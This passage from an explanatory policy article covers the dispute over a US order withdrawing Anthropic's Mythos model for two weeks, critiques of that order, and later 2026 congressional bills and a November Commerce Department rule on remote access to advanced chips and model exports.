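The benefit of the delay depends on the disputed facts. If the government was right, the shutdown kept people from using a serious weakness while Anthropic repaired it. If Anthropic was right, anyone could have got the same results from Kimi K2.7 throughout. Either way, the organisations using Mythos to defend their networks lost it for two weeks. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from the think tank R Street Institute, quotes one critic who called the order an "own goal" for national defence. The institute also argued that every program has weaknesses that need repair, so a government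 that withdraws a product over each one will do so often. Anthropic similarly objected that the standard would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied it to every developer.

### American action after June

Congress was already considering a bill that would give the department the authority it had claimed. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the department regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the department's own opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

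The Senate was still considering the bill in July, when Blaze Media's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) argued that the bill went too far. The opinion piece accepted that a Chinese firm that cannot buy advanced chips should not be able to rent them instead. But it said the need for a licence should depend on how much lasting capability a transaction hands over. The department would then require a licence to transfer weights but would normally allow ordinary use of a monitored service. The piece also warned that friendly countries would build their own alternatives if Washington could cut them off without notice.

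The article mentions reports that China was preparing to restrict foreign access to its own best models. If China does so, there could be fewer foreign substitutes for an American model, and an American restriction might work better than it would have in June.

Other proposals dealt with oversight or chips. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to outside audits twice a year and report serious incidents to regulators, which would give outsiders more information about dangerous models. In August, two senators introduced four bills on export enforcement, espionage and tracking China's AI capabilities, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). As IANS describes them, none would require a licence to export a model, though regular tracking of Chinese models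 could supply the evidence on foreign availability that officials did not publish in June.

The department's next major rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wanted to stop companies from getting round the chip controls by using data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau and certain other places. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later takes on such customers. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

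The licence applies to the chips, which are physical goods that someone has to ship or transfer. The department therefore did not have to claim, as it had in June, that using a computer remotely is an export. Mayer Brown's lawyers had suggested that the department do something comparable for models by publishing technical thresholds, so that every developer would know in advance which models needed a licence. The November rule set no such thresholds.

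In early December three more bills on chips and chip-making equipment were close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Bloomberg) that congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. As Eastland describes them, these bills also do not cover models. The November rule had deleted the 2025 control on model weights, so an official who wanted to stop the export of a particular model that month would probably have had to write to its developer again.
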